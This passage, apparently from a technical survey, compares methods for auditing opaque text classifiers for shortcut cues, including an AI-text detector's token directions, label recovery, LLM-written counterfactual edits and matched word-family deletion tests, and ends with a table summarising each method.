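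"Endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing" appeared at the AI end of the directions from all four language models. The human end had casual words such as "anyway" and "basically". Vishnyakov and Gaintseva interpret this as a contrast between polished and casual writing. But the human end also includes the British spellings "analysed", "organise", "programme" and "licences", and the AI end includes the American spellings "behaviors", "color" and "favorable". One of their sources of human text is XSum, a collection of BBC news articles, so the detector may have learned to treat British spelling as a sign of a human author. An auditor could test this by changing only the spelling.

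Vishnyakov and Gaintseva warn that such lists are noisy when read from a single layer, so they rely on tokens that recur across layers. The directions are also classifier weights, so they may include suppressors. The difference between the average activations for human and AI text would be easier to interpret as a description of the two classes, but detectors built on it transferred much less well to other kinds of text.

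Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also tested how much of the performance simple counts could explain. They trained a logistic regression on patterns such as dashes, markdown formatting, formal connectives, casual hedges and leftover prompt text. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, as a percentage, on two collections of test sets.

| Collection | Simple counts | Lead of the full detector |
|---|---|---|
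| MIRAGE | 76 to 82 | 13 to 24 points |
| DetectRL | 88 to 91 | 9 to 12 points |

They conclude that the activations contain information beyond these surface features. The gap doesn't show that this information is non-lexical, because the patterns cover only a small part of the vocabulary. A classifier trained on all word counts would be a better baseline. The simple classifier learned from the human and AI labels, so it isn't a surrogate for the detector.

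### Recovering the meaning of unnamed labels

Sometimes an auditor has an undocumented classifier that returns only "0" or "1". In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to recover what such labels mean without using probabilities, activations or training data.

Their method takes words from WordNet, a dictionary that links general words to more specific ones, and has a language model write a sentence for each word. The classifier labels these sentences, which gives a first set of examples for each label. The method then enlarges the sets with related words and paraphrases. It also adds a collection of harmful texts, because language models often refuse to write harmful sentences.

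The next step selects sentences that are typical of their label. An encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, and a decoder turns a slightly altered embedding back into a paraphrase. A binary search finds the most random noise that can be added to the embedding while at least, say, 70% of the paraphrases keep the label. Sentences score well if they tolerate a lot of noise, lie close to the average embedding for their label and lie far from the averages for other labels. A language model proposes short descriptions of the selected sentences, and an inference model counts how many of the sentences entail each description.

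Du and colleagues tested this on five classifiers. On average, the classifiers gave 92.24% of the generated sentences the label they were generated for. This figure measures the consistency of the examples, not the accuracy of the descriptions. The descriptions for an emotion classifier were nearly perfect, such as "joy, cheerfulness" for joy. The description for spam was "irrationality, trustlessness", and the one for jailbreak prompts was "fulfillment, prerequisites", which does not indicate what the classifier does.

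They also examined an undocumented classifier from the Hugging Face model hub. Sentences for label 0 were mostly critical and those for label 1 mostly favourable, so they inferred that it classifies sentiment. The embedding of label 0 was closest to that of "very negative" in a known sentiment classifier, with a similarity of 0.36, but its similarity to ordinary mail in a spam classifier was 0.31. The inference is plausible, but they had no documentation to check it against.

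The method is less suited to finding shortcuts such as a "(Reuters)" tag or a newsgroup header. A general language model writing about dictionary words is unlikely to produce them, and selecting typical sentences favours the broad meaning of a label over odd cues. An auditor with unlabelled texts of the right kind could instead train a surrogate on word families, which also requires no access to the classifier beyond its decisions.

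### Editing texts to test for reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK changes a cue in a realistic text while keeping the text's meaning, which none of the methods above does. It also searches for the cues, so an auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on some cue but cannot name it can find the cue and measure its effect in four steps.

In the first step, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It has to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as a test for "never", "no" or "not" in the hypothesis. On natural language inference it proposed 625 patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and had a second language model check the code, which left 172 candidates.

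The second step tests each pattern's association with a label. It splits the examples into two parts, 70% and 30%. To pass, a pattern must be significantly associated with a label in the first part, after correction for the number of tests, and again in the second, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The step then keeps the ten passing patterns with the best combined score for odds ratio, coverage (the share of the class that contains the pattern) and precision.

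The third step is to check the classifier's predictions on unedited examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If a classifier relies on negation as a sign of contradiction, it should wrongly predict contradiction more often for these examples than for examples without negation. All ten patterns passed this test for both BERT and RoBERTa.

The last step is the rewriting test. The code checks that GPT-4o's edit has removed the pattern, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without seeing the original one. Rejected edits go back with comments for up to three further attempts. For each accepted pair, the shift is

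Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text).

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and significant at the 1% level. They confirmed 9 of the 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in three training runs. Three measures of word overlap, the cue that HANS tests, had the largest effects. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. On film reviews, they tested only BERT in a single run and confirmed none of the eight word lists, and none of five in a second collection.

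The results for RoBERTa are the best evidence against inferring reliance from correlation. The third step already used the classifier's own predictions, yet the edits did not confirm four patterns that passed it. Examples with a pattern can differ from examples without it in many other ways, any of which may cause the errors. A surrogate's weights have the same weakness, because they also come from predictions on unedited texts.

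The strength of an association did not predict the size of its effect either. Across the ten patterns, the fall in BERT's probability had a rank correlation of −0.30 with the odds ratio and 0.72 with coverage. Ten patterns are too few for a general rule, and the three with the largest effects all measure word overlap. Still, it makes sense that a classifier learns more from a moderate association that covers most of a class than from a strong one that covers 1% of it.

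### Limits of edits written by a language model

An edit can accidentally change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the label, including 45 of the 50 for natural language inference. The failures were subtle, such as "never" becoming "rarely". They could still matter because even a perfect classifier should become less confident of contradiction when an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair. If 10% of edits did this and each lowered the probability of contradiction by 70 percentage points, the average shift would be −7 points, about the size of several confirmed effects.

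This objection is weaker for the three patterns that only BERT uses, because both classifiers received the same edits and a change of meaning should have affected RoBERTa too. For the six patterns confirmed on both, the edits alone can't rule out a change of meaning.

An edit can also leave part of the cue in place. In one published example, the original hypothesis, about Hindu and Buddhist temples, contains "neither", "nor" and "no one", and the edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The list of negation words contains "can't" but not "cannot", so the code accepts the edit although the sentence still contains a negation. The test measures reliance on the listed words and may underestimate how much BERT relies on negation in general.

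Removing several patterns in one edit can also exaggerate the effect of each. On the toxicity data, when the edits removed only interjections, these no longer had a significant effect on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava compare each edited text only with its original, not with similar edits that leave the cue unchanged, so part of the shift in the classifier's output could come from GPT-4o's writing style.

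The search is limited to patterns that can be written as a line of code, which Ravuru and Srivastava say excludes topics and styles. But it finds cues that statistics on single words miss. On the toxicity data, the ten words with the strongest associations were all insults, whereas the ten coded patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups in the annotations. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search to human preferences between chatbot answers, most of the patterns concerned length or layout. In one subset, answers of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of rejection. They had no classifier to test on the preference data, so these results describe only the data.

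### A deletion test for a word family

A program can check any text for a word family by testing whether the text's loading on the corresponding factor is above a threshold, such as 0.5. This makes some topics and styles testable. The family comes from correlations, though, so the auditor still needs to edit texts to find out whether an opaque classifier relies on it.

The auditor should fix the list of words before looking at any results. One option is to take the strongest words until they account for 80% of the factor's total in the collection, counting both strength and frequency. The auditor should then test on texts that were not used to find the family.

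The auditor then makes two versions of each text. The first leaves out all words from the family. The second leaves out the same number of other words, each matched to a family word by part of speech and approximate frequency in the collection. If "unfortunately" occurs in 2% of texts, its match might be another adverb that occurs in about 2%. Matching matters because any deletion shortens the text and may damage its grammar, and because rare words usually carry more information than common ones. A matched word could itself happen to be a cue, so the auditor should draw new matches perhaps 20 times and average the scores.

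The effect of the family on one text is

*D* = *s*(text without matched words) − *s*(text without the family),

where *s* is the classifier's log-odds for the class. Suppose a refusal scores 1.8 in its original form, 1.6 on average without matched words and 0.3 without apologies. Then *D* is 1.3. Comparing only with the original would have given 1.5 and credited the family with 0.2 points of general damage.

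Log-odds are better than probabilities for measuring the effect of a deletion, because a probability near 1 changes little even when the log-odds fall substantially. A fall of 1.5 in the log-odds changes the probability from 0.998 to 0.989 in one text and from 0.62 to 0.27 in another. If the classifier returns only labels, the auditor can compare how many decisions each deletion changes.

Deleting the words tests whether the classifier uses them, whether or not it should, so the deletion doesn't have to preserve the correct label. To find out whether the words affect the prediction when the text still contains proper evidence for the label, the auditor also needs rewrites like those of Ravuru and Srivastava, with matched rewrites as a control.

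| Deleting the family | Rewriting without it, same label | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction shifts | Prediction shifts | The classifier relies on these particular words, which may be a shortcut. |
| Prediction shifts | Little change | Other words in the rewritten text do the same work, as with praise in film reviews. |
| Little change | Little change | The family accompanies the real cue, or another cue in the text makes it redundant. |
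| Little change | Prediction shifts | The rewriting changed something else, such as length or tone. |

In the third case, the auditor can delete several correlated families together to test for redundancy. If that has no effect either, the classifier may be relying on structural cues, such as the numbered lists for which sequence words were a proxy in the earlier example.

Auditors can also add a family's words to texts that lack them, and add matched words to copies of the same texts. Comparing the two shows whether the family is enough to change the prediction. For example, an auditor could add an apology to a helpful reply, since the reply remains helpful.

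The auditor can also compare each measured effect with the surrogate's prediction, which requires recomputing the loadings for both edited versions. If the surrogate predicts an average *D* of 1.2 and the classifier's is 1.3, the close match is good evidence for the ranking. If the measured value is 0.1, the surrogate matched the classifier's outputs without capturing what drives them.

Rare families need a larger sample than one might expect. For the pattern with the highest odds ratio, Ravuru and Srivastava had only 27 pairs, and the average shift was 0.316 standard deviations. At their 1% significance level, they would need about 120 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An auditor who tests 20 families should also correct for the number of tests and include a few low-ranked families. If these move the prediction as much as the top-ranked ones, the ranking has little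 value.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked word families | Which groups of words predict the label or the classifier's decisions? | Texts, with labels or the classifier's outputs | The words may only accompany the real cue. |
| Probe | Do the activations contain this property? | Activations and labels for the property | It may memorise, or find information that the classifier ignores. |
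| Removal of directions | Does the output depend on this information? | A probe, and the ability to edit activations | It may leave copies of the information behind or remove correlated information. |
| LIME | Which words matter near this text? | Outputs for altered copies | The result may not hold for other texts. |
| Integrated gradients, relevance propagation | How does one score divide among the words? | Access to the network | Interactions can cancel, and a ranking for the corpus depends on how scores are combined. |
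| TCAV | Does a step towards this concept raise the class score? | Activations, gradients and examples of a chosen concept | It can't find an unsuspected concept, and the examples may share another property. |
| Vocabulary reading, as in Vishnyakov and Gaintseva | Which tokens lie along a learned direction? | A language model's activations and output layer | Token lists are noisy and may describe only part of the direction. |
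| Label recovery, as in Du and colleagues | What does an unnamed label mean? | Labels for generated sentences | Descriptions can be vague, and generated sentences may lack the shortcut. |
| Coded patterns and edits, as in Ravuru and Srivastava | Does removing this pattern change the prediction when the label stays the same? | Labelled texts, predicted probabilities and language models to write and check edits | Edits may change the meaning, keep part of the cue or remove several cues. |
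| Matched deletion of a word family | Do these words matter more than similar words? | A word family and the classifier's outputs | Redundant cues can hide the effect, and deletions can produce unnatural text. |
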